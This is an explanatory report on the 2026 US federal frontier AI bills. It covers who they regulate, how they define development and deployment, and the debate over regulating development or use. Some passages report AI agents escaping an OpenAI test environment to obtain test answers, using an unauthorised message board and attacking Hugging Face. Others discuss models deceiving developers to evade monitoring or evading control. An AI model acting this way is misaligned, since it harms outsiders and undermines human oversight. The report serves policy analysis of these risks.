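# Who a federal frontier AI bill covers: regulating model development, and the revenue threshold for developers

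## The federal bills and what a coverage rule does

Frontier AI bills are proposed federal laws that would put safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Members of the US Congress released several during 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own draft. None has become law. The bills differ widely in how much power they would give the government over developers, but each needs a coverage rule, the definitions that determine who has these duties. Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, for example, a bank that screens loans with AI would have no duties, and neither would a startup whose chatbot runs on another company's model.

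### One system, from training to a person

Take an invented case. A company spends several months training a language model: its computers adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model handles text well. Staff then refine the model and test it. All of this is development, and the company is the developer. Before any customer sees the model, the developer's own engineers start writing code and running experiments with it, which is internal use. Some weeks later the developer opens the model to paying customers as an online service. That is deployment, or release. (A developer can also deploy a model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can run or alter it; the result is an open-weight model.)

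A software firm pays for access to a model and uses it to build a tool that ranks loan applications. A bank buys the tool and turns down an applicant based on the tool's ranking. Both the firm and the bank are deployers, meaning businesses that use someone else's model in their own products or decisions.

Each of these parties controls something the others do not. Only the developer can hold back a dangerous model before outsiders have it. But the developer may never learn that the loan applicant exists, and only the bank can have a loan officer review the refusal. Harm can also start at any stage. Thieves might copy the weights before release, which a law about lending decisions would do nothing to stop. The loan tool might also discriminate, and a law about training would do little for the applicant.

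An AI system has already caused harm before release, and no deployer or customer could have prevented it. When six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of them, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced system had that same week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

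Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, duties cluster at the developer's end:

| Stage | Who acts | Main duties under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer | Larger developers register with the Commerce Department and publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Developer's staff | Larger developers send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
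| Release | Developer | Every developer of a frontier model publishes a report on it, at or before release |
| Product | Deployer | None |
| Decision about a person | Deployer | None |

The empty rows are deliberate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that states could keep regulating deployers and users, and that generally applicable laws would stay in force. So the loan applicant would still rely on existing lending and discrimination law.

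### Which activity, which model, which company

A coverage rule sets which activities bring a company under the law, which models count, and which companies owe the duties. The July bill covers developing, internally using and deploying a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model, and its duties get heavier as its revenue and AI spending pass certain amounts.

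A company must meet all three conditions before it has any duties, as four hypothetical cases show. A bank that takes in tens of billions of dollars a year but has trained no frontier model is not covered. A university group that trains a small model to predict protein shapes is developing AI, but it is not covered either, because its model is not general-purpose and is far below the computing threshold. A startup with hardly any revenue that has trained one model above that threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a report at release and notify the government of serious incidents, but it does not need a risk plan or an annual audit. A company with billions in revenue and even more in AI spending must meet all four requirements and also submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge a developer's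 safety practices.

None of the three tests could single out the intended companies alone. A revenue test with no model test would cover the bank, and a computing test with no financial test would apply equally to the startup and the giant. The sponsors promoted the bill's narrow coverage. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in the statement from Obernolte's office that it would reach only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and would leave startups alone.

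How much power a bill gives regulators is separate from how many developers it covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranked the proposals under consideration in early December by what regulators could do to a developer, such as test its models, license them or block them. A bill at the top of that ranking could still cover very few firms.

### Catastrophic risk

The coverage rule fixes who owes duties. A further definition, of "catastrophic risk", fixes most of what the duties are about, and it narrows the July bill at least as much as the company tests do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,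 in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
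- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Some risks are still excluded. These include risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than this general kind of AI model, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage because the sponsors excluded lost equity value from the definition of property.

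If a model acting without supervision broke into a power company's network and did $2 billion of damage, the risk of that event would be catastrophic under the bill, provided it was foreseeable. If the same $2 billion came from forty unrelated break-ins at $50 million each, no single incident would reach the damage threshold, so the risk would probably fall outside the definition. But the bill doesn't define "single incident", and a court might group connected attacks together. The loan tool falls outside the definition however many applicants it wrongs, because a biased ranking is not one of the kinds of conduct the bill lists. Most everyday complaints about AI also fall outside it.

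A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. Such incidents include theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model, with no minimum number of victims. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk.

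Under the bill, an IVO would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment. Because the bill sets no fixed limit on risk, a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would make a less useful one fail.

### The proposals of 2026

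The sequence began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4 that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were behind it. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have preempted state rules aimed at model development for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a voluntary federal testing program, a study of content moderation and disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI among the draft's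 other parts. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

After seven weeks of comments, the frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan and four others, three members from each party. It is numbered H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors had narrowed the preemption and sharpened the provisions on auditing and reporting. The bill would require the very largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In a congressional release on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it still had flaws he wanted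 fixed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, described it as "not perfect" at the launch. By late August he wanted to add rules on containing models during testing, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He was also pressing for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

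Other federal proposals would affect the same companies. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told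 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the November election.

On October 16, Politico published a leaked copy of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but credited it with better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that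 the company would revise it.

The bills grew tougher after the election. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried, and the full text was to follow. The updated bill keeps the IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a sponsor this time, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

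That same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text came out on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would let the Commerce Department block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues rate the act the strongest of the current proposals.

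Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed in the Senate with the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his release on Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, it would not preempt stronger state laws, although preemption had been half of the deal in June.

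### Where things stand

As of early December 2026, these are all proposals, and some, such as the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, and Anthropic's text, a company's suggestion, are not yet formally bills. Any bill, including H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act, lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor who wants to continue must then reintroduce it under a new number.

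Democrats take control of both houses at the same moment. That should help Trahan and Schiff, whose party will run the committees, and it makes a return to the June bargain less likely. A bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a Republican cosponsor like Maloy still matters. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress enacted it in January, developers would not face most of its requirements until the middle of 2028.

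The White House's SI Force has, without a statute, given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The approval step in Schiff's bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

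## Where the bills draw the line between development, deployment and use

The part of the Great American AI Act draft that would displace state law focuses on model development, but several of the draft's safety duties apply when a developer releases a model or uses it inside the company. When the draft came out in June, Erin Houchin praised it for setting "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed", as quoted in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* similarly described a framework for frontier development that largely left deployment to the states. Both descriptions fit the provisions on state law better than they fit the safety duties.

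### The June draft: everything before release

The draft defines "development" as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Collecting data, training the model and testing it for dangerous abilities all count if they happen before release, but the same safety test run after release does not. The word "directed" also covers work by outside contractors, such as people the developer pays to rate the model's answers.

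States could still regulate the implementation, deployment, distribution, offering and use of AI products, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

The draft uses this definition to determine which state laws it would override, not what developers must do under federal law. Those federal duties are in a separate part of the draft and continue after a model is released. A large developer's published safety plan must cover "both internal and external deployment decisions", according to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

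The term "internal deployment" makes it harder to tell where development ends. If use inside the company counts as deployment, development ends when staff start using the model, perhaps months before any customer does. If only outside release counts, the staff's use during those months is part of development. The definition alone does not settle which reading is right.

### The July bill: who gets the model, and why

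LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's official title as "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". The bill defines deployment but not development or internal use, both of which it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend.

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", except when access is given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Whether a model has been deployed therefore depends on who receives it and for what main purpose, not on the date.

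Lending an unfinished model to an outside laboratory to check whether it can help make a virus is not deployment, because the laboratory is evaluating the model. Sharing the model with contractors who help train it isn't deployment either. Selling early access to 10,000 customers is almost certainly deployment, even if the developer learns from their complaints, because the customers mainly want to use the model. A free trial for a few hundred invited testers is harder to classify. Deployment triggers a public report, so a developer that wanted to delay the report would have a reason to call the trial an evaluation.

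A developer that releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, for example to a defense agency, has still deployed it. The developer may send its report privately to the Commerce Department and wait to publish the report until it first releases the model without those terms.

The bill also doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether sharing a model within a corporate group counts as deployment. A developer might share an unreleased model with a sister company that designs computer chips. If the sister company is a third party, the developer has deployed the model and must publish a report. If the two companies count as one enterprise, this is internal use, and the developer has to provide at most a confidential risk summary. The bill adds affiliates' revenue together when it measures a developer's size, which weakly supports the second reading, but its definition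 of "deploy" doesn't mention affiliates.

### Changes to a model after release

Developers keep changing their models after release, and the bill requires a new report when a change amounts to a "substantial modification". It defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing a weight, adding a feature, and enabling fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Letting the model operate a customer's computer might qualify, but a cosmetic change such as a new color scheme would not.

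The bill also uses "substantial modification" in another sense. It counts the computing power used for a frontier model's original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". There the phrase must mean more training. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan uses it the same way.

A developer could train a released model for two more months, make it far better at finding security flaws in software, and offer it through the same website with the same features. Under the strict definition, this would not be a substantial modification, because the way the developer deploys the model has not changed. The developer would owe a new report only if the improved model were "new", another word the bill does not define. A regulator would probably decide that it was. The bill also gives the Under Secretary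 of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the program, 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria could fix the problem, but fixing the definition would be simpler.

### The developer's duties from training to release

A few years after enactment, a developer large enough to be subject to the July bill's heavier duties might begin training a frontier model in January. It might then give the model to its own engineers in June and start selling access in September.

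Before January, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. Without one, it may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, and each day of violation could cost $10,000. The statement covers the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and reveals little about the model.

The developer must also publish a safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk, that applies to each of its frontier models. The framework must state the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, and explain how it tests for them. It must also cover the security of unpublished weights, which matters as soon as the training run saves its first copy.

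In June the framework applies to the engineers' work. In it, the developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding whether to use a model internally. Because the developer has to follow its own framework, skipping a promised review would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the developer decides without outside approval and publishes no report on the model at this point. Its summary of internal risks, normally due every three months, could reach the department well after the engineers have started using the model.

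The public report due by the September release covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must send the department a complete copy.

Developers can have to report incidents at any of these stages. The report, due within 72 hours, must state whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The July bill's list of incidents includes models that deceive their developers, and the Future of Privacy Forum found no similar item in the June draft. The addition matters most before release, when the developer's staff may be the only people working with the model.

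The Secretary's emergency orders can also apply at every stage, and they can be partial. An order might stop engineers from giving a model internet access but let them continue to test it offline. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by using the suspended model's outputs to train a new one.

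The July bill therefore regulates how developers use their models internally and offer them to customers, as well as how they build them. A small frontier developer that never released a model would have few duties other than reporting incidents.

Deployers have no routine duties, but they could still be subject to an emergency order if they knew of it and worked with the developer to get around it. A cloud company that kept selling access to a suspended model at the developer's request might face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, but someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and ran them independently probably would not.

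### Eight cases

The table applies both texts to eight activities. "Outside" means outside the June draft's definition of development, so states could still regulate the activity.

| Activity | June draft | July bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the long first run on broad data | Development | Development | It comes before release, and no third party has the model |
| Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Development before release; unclear afterward | Development; unclear whether an update needs a new report | Neither text clearly separates an updated model from a new one |
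| A customer's fine-tuning | Probably outside | Unclear | The customer may or may not have "trained" a frontier model |
| Internal coding agents, which write software and run experiments for the staff | Unclear | Internal use | No third party has the model, but the June draft also refers to internal deployment |
| Access sold online | Outside | Deployment | Customers can use the model |
| Publication of weights | Outside | Deployment | Anyone can copy and modify the model |
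| A startup's companion chatbot, built on another company's model | Outside | No duties for the startup | The startup is a deployer |
| A vendor's hiring tool, built the same way | Outside | No duties for vendor or employer | Both are deployers |

Fine-tuning by a customer is the hardest activity to classify. A hospital chain might download an open-weight frontier model and train it further on medical notes, using 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the bill's threshold. The bill adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run, so the adapted model is still a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity that "has trained" a frontier model, which, read literally, might include the hospital chain.

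A hospital chain that fine-tunes a frontier model itself probably does not become a frontier developer under the bill. The bill counts modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of one company improving its own work. The literal reading would also make many ordinary businesses frontier developers, although the sponsors promised to reach only a handful of firms. Adding a sentence about downstream fine-tuning would remove the doubt. If the hospital chain instead used the original developer's online fine-tuning service, that developer might owe a new report for opening the service, because the bill lists enabling fine-tuning as an example of a substantial modification.

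Reinforcement learning on a released model raises a similar problem in the June draft. If the improved version is a separate model, the extra training comes before "its deployment" and counts as development. If it is still the old model, the training comes after deployment and doesn't count. The first reading makes more sense, since developers routinely build new versions from old ones and the second would exclude much of that work from the definition.

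Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment even if the developer charges nothing. If the developer was already selling access online, publication could require a second report, because the bill lists releasing a weight as an example of a substantial modification. The duty to secure weights covers only "nonpublic" ones, so it would no longer apply to the published copy.

An internal coding agent that helps build the next model is part of both internal use and development. This overlap causes few problems under the July bill, because emergency orders can cover either activity and, for the very largest developers, the IVO must look at the risks of internal use as well as those of release.

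The chatbot and the hiring tool are easy to classify as long as an outside firm makes them. But a frontier developer might also launch its own companion chatbot. If it built the chatbot on a model already on sale, it would have to report again only if the new feature required another assessment of catastrophic risk. A chatbot that made lonely teenagers dependent on it probably wouldn't require one. DLA Piper expects the June draft to leave state laws on companion bots in place, and the July bill expressly lets states protect minors from harmful AI systems.

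A developer's personnel department might use an unreleased model internally to rank job applicants. If the model rejected qualified women, the developer would not have to mention this in its regular summary to the Commerce Department, which covers only catastrophic risks. Applicants would have to rely on employment law. McGuireWoods likewise says that, for businesses in general, courts and regulators will mostly judge the organization that used the tool by its own decisions and controls.

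### The bills of November and December

The three newer proposals also concentrate on developers, but they put the government's main check at different points. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. It would let the government block dangerous models, and like the MONITOR Act it relies on IVOs for assessments. If the revision keeps the July definitions, a developer could still decide on its own to let engineers start using a coding agent, and the IVO would examine the risks as part of its continuing work.

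Senator Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the MONITOR Act as a way to place guardrails on "frontier development", but the act's approval requirement applies later, when a model is released. That would cover selling online access to a model and, on any ordinary meaning of the word "release", publishing its weights. By itself, the requirement would not stop a developer from finishing a dangerous model and using it in-house for a year. To cover internal use, the act would need a separate rule or a definition of release that includes it.

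The SAFE AI Act draft deals with internal use most directly. Its government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would test the coding agent before the engineers could use it. The July FRONTIER Act requires only the developer's own review at that point.

The SAFE AI Act would also apply earlier, during training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require developers to set and keep to limits on the inputs to frontier development, which might include computing power, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Even if the coding agent passed the test, its developer might still have to keep people in charge of the experiments the agent ran.

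The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the hiring tool, without being told to, broke into an applicant's email account to check a reference. The applicant might have a claim against the company that trained the underlying model, even though another firm built the tool and an employer was running it. This would extend developers' responsibility into the deployer's stage, where the July FRONTIER Act requires little of them beyond reporting serious incidents.

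## Should the law reach development, products or use?

AI can do harm while a company is training a model, after the model has become a product, or when someone misuses that product. People who want a federal law disagree about which of these it should address. Anthropic's chief executive and supporters of the FRONTIER Act would start with the companies that train frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would have Congress punish harmful uses and leave companies mostly free to build. The consumer advocates, labor unions and House Democrats who rejected the June draft want protection from AI products and uses as well.

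### Starting with the developer

The main argument for regulating development is that the developer makes safety decisions that nobody else can make, including a customer such as a bank that rents the model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer added and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

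Timing matters more for open-weight models, because a check does little good after the weights are published. A developer that sells access online can fix the model or shut it off for every customer at once. But once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and the developer can't delete them even if ordered to.

Few companies train models of this size, which makes the rules easier to enforce. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for placing no requirements on the vast majority of AI companies and saving the closest scrutiny for the largest developers. A new office in the Commerce Department could plausibly monitor a handful of companies, but it could not monitor every employer with a hiring tool.

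One duty on the developer can also replace many duties on the businesses that use its model. Suppose 5,000 businesses build products on the same model, and the model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the developer trains the model to refuse, every product built on it gets some protection. Otherwise each business needs its own filter, and anyone who wants the instructions will look for the product with the weakest filter.

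This doesn't work for the loan tool. Whether its rankings discriminate depends on the data the software firm gave it and on how much weight the bank puts on the score, and the model's developer sees neither. King supports the bill but concedes that the model may one day stop being the right thing to regulate, because controls on the model would not cover later customization or the behavior of finished products.

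So the argument for regulating development is strongest for dangers that are much the same in every product, such as help with weapons. The bills' definitions of catastrophic risk cover roughly those dangers. The loan tool may still need regulating, but under other rules.

### What happened at OpenAI

Until the summer of 2026, the claim that a model could attack outsiders before its release rested mostly on experiments and argument. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed such an attack. Its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while the company was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but the immediate damage was limited.

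METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the attack. About 700 AI agents had taken part to try to get the answers to their test, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI had also missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing. The first was in late May, when an internal team saw one of them using a message board that the agents had set up without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses gaps at the company, including how far its safeguards covered internal tests.

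These models had no deployers or customers at the time of the test, so duties on either group would not have helped. That is good evidence that the law should start with development.

It is less clear that the July FRONTIER Act would have prevented the attack. OpenAI would have had to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, so Hugging Face might have learned sooner who was responsible. But the May warning probably would not have been reportable, since the bill counts a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Before the attack, the bill would mainly have required OpenAI to write a safety plan, follow it, and have an IVO judge whether it was adequate. An evaluator working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, would have had a better chance of hearing about the message board and asking questions. Even that would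 not have guaranteed prevention, since OpenAI's own staff saw the warning and the attack still went ahead.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. No statute required the pause, and opponents of new rules can fairly cite it as a sign that developers will act on their own. But on August 26 OpenAI had published its lessons from the Hugging Face attack, and less than four weeks later it had to stop work because another model had gained internet access.

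Both incidents show that the danger can arise before a model is released. But they come from one company, and neither came near the bills' threshold for a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how often the danger will arise or how bad it could get.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei wants development rules to go further than reports and safety plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His November sequel outlines a law to bring that about. It would require outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and risk assessments, including one each time a developer began training a new frontier model. The government could block dangerous training or internal use as well as releases.

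The outline also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to make better AI models. AI companies have done a mild form of this for years, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. In the extreme form, a model might build its own successor, which would build another, with no person involved or able to follow what was happening. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

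To draw a line in between, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (quoted in Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

If a developer finished training such a model on March 1, it could not use the model for research on the next one until April 30 under a 60-day wait, or May 30 under a 90-day wait. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The proposal's wording would not stop the developer from selling the new model during the wait, so customers might be using it to draft contracts before the developer's researchers could use it to design its successor.

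Only a law about development could impose this rule. Building a better model hurts nobody at the time, so a law against harmful use would not cover it. A law about products would not apply if the developer kept the model in-house. But the rule would have to cover rival developers as well as the one that trained the model. Otherwise a competitor could rent the new model on March 2 and use it to improve its own. Amodei's wording seems broad enough to include rivals, but a bill would need to say so explicitly.

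The hardest part would be deciding which models are significantly more capable. A developer could improve a model in ten small steps, argue that none of them was significant, and never have to wait. It could also argue that a task such as fixing a slow piece of code was ordinary engineering and did not enhance capabilities. An agency would need tests for both questions, and people inside the company to check the developer's answers.

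Anthropic has started a much shorter version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to improve future models. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that the delay could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer almost too weak to discuss and compared it to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

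Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, is more favorable to the idea. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. These are middle values from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, so the ten-step developer could not avoid it.

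Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, which an American statute cannot secure. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. A two-month delay is much shorter than the years Lifland has in mind, but it would probably slow development more than a rule about products or harmful uses, because those rules don't limit the pace of internal research.

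### Andreessen Horowitz's case for regulating use

Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, argues the opposite in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He says governments have usually regulated how people use technology. When the internet was growing, lawmakers put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects its computers, but people who broke the law online were still liable. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but does not create special rules for making hammers.

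The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* applies this to fraud. Congress could prohibit fraud and prosecute the people who commit it, or it could ask everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might misuse it. The firm calls the second approach "a bank shot". In a16z's podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault said an impact assessment might prevent fraud in some circumstances, but he thought the chances were small.

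He is probably right about fraud, which has a culprit with a motive, a victim who can complain, and a loss that a court can measure. An assessment that a company wrote two years earlier, without knowing of either person, adds little.

The firm also argues in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that rules on development are hard to define, easy to get around and likely to go out of date. It would rather wait until people understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger AI adds to what was already possible. The FRONTIER Act's two meanings of "substantial modification" illustrate the definition problem, as does the question of what would trigger Amodei's wait. But laws on use have vague terms too. Courts have spent generations working out what counts as "negligent" or "deceptive", and few people see that as a reason to repeal the laws that use those terms.

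Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, so it has a financial interest in keeping their costs down. But the view has support elsewhere. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, also rejects constraining AI development as the main way to manage risk, and opposes licensing systems that would protect established companies from new rivals.

Comparing AI models to hammers favors regulating use, because one person with a hammer can do only so much damage and the police usually know whom to arrest. But the government does regulate how companies make some other products. A drug maker needs approval before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, because too many people would die if the government waited to punish someone after a disaster. The disagreement is therefore about whether frontier models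 are more like hammers or airliners, and the history of the internet doesn't settle it.

Andreessen Horowitz itself supports some measures aimed at models rather than their use. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It also suggests that developers of the more powerful base models publish a short list of facts, such as who built the model and what it is for. The roadmap does not explain what a developer would have to do if the tests found a dangerous ability. A law on harmful use would not address that danger until somebody got hurt.

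### Can existing law reach the wrongdoer in time?

a16z is right that using AI is no defense in court. Its essay on the roles of Congress and the states cites an advisory from California's attorney general explaining that existing state law on unfair business practices and civil rights can protect people from misuse of AI. How well existing law protects them depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

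| Harm | Whom existing law could pursue | Could it act before the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer clones a voice to steal money | The scammer, if the police can find them | Mostly by deterrence |
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | The employer, and perhaps the vendor | Sometimes, if the employer checks the tool for fear of a lawsuit |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself | Perhaps the company that runs the chatbot | Only if the company expects to pay |
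| A foreign group uses a model to design a pathogen | The group, though US police may have no way to arrest anyone | Rarely |
| AI agents attack a company during an internal test | Perhaps the developer, for negligence | Only if the developer expects to pay |

The pathogen case is plausible. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) mentions a September report in which Anthropic described how criminals, and groups backed by foreign governments, had used its models for help in designing bombs and lethal germs. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, but an American prosecutor cannot arrest an intelligence officer who stays in another country, and prison will not deter an attacker who expects to die. The developer can refuse the request and close the account that day.

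Andreessen Horowitz wants courts to presume that users are liable for what a model produces in answer to their prompts. The developer would be liable if it was clearly at fault, for instance if it had designed a product to break the law. This presumption makes sense when the user is a scammer, but not when the user is a teenager who is also the victim. The firm accepts that children and mental health may need special rules.

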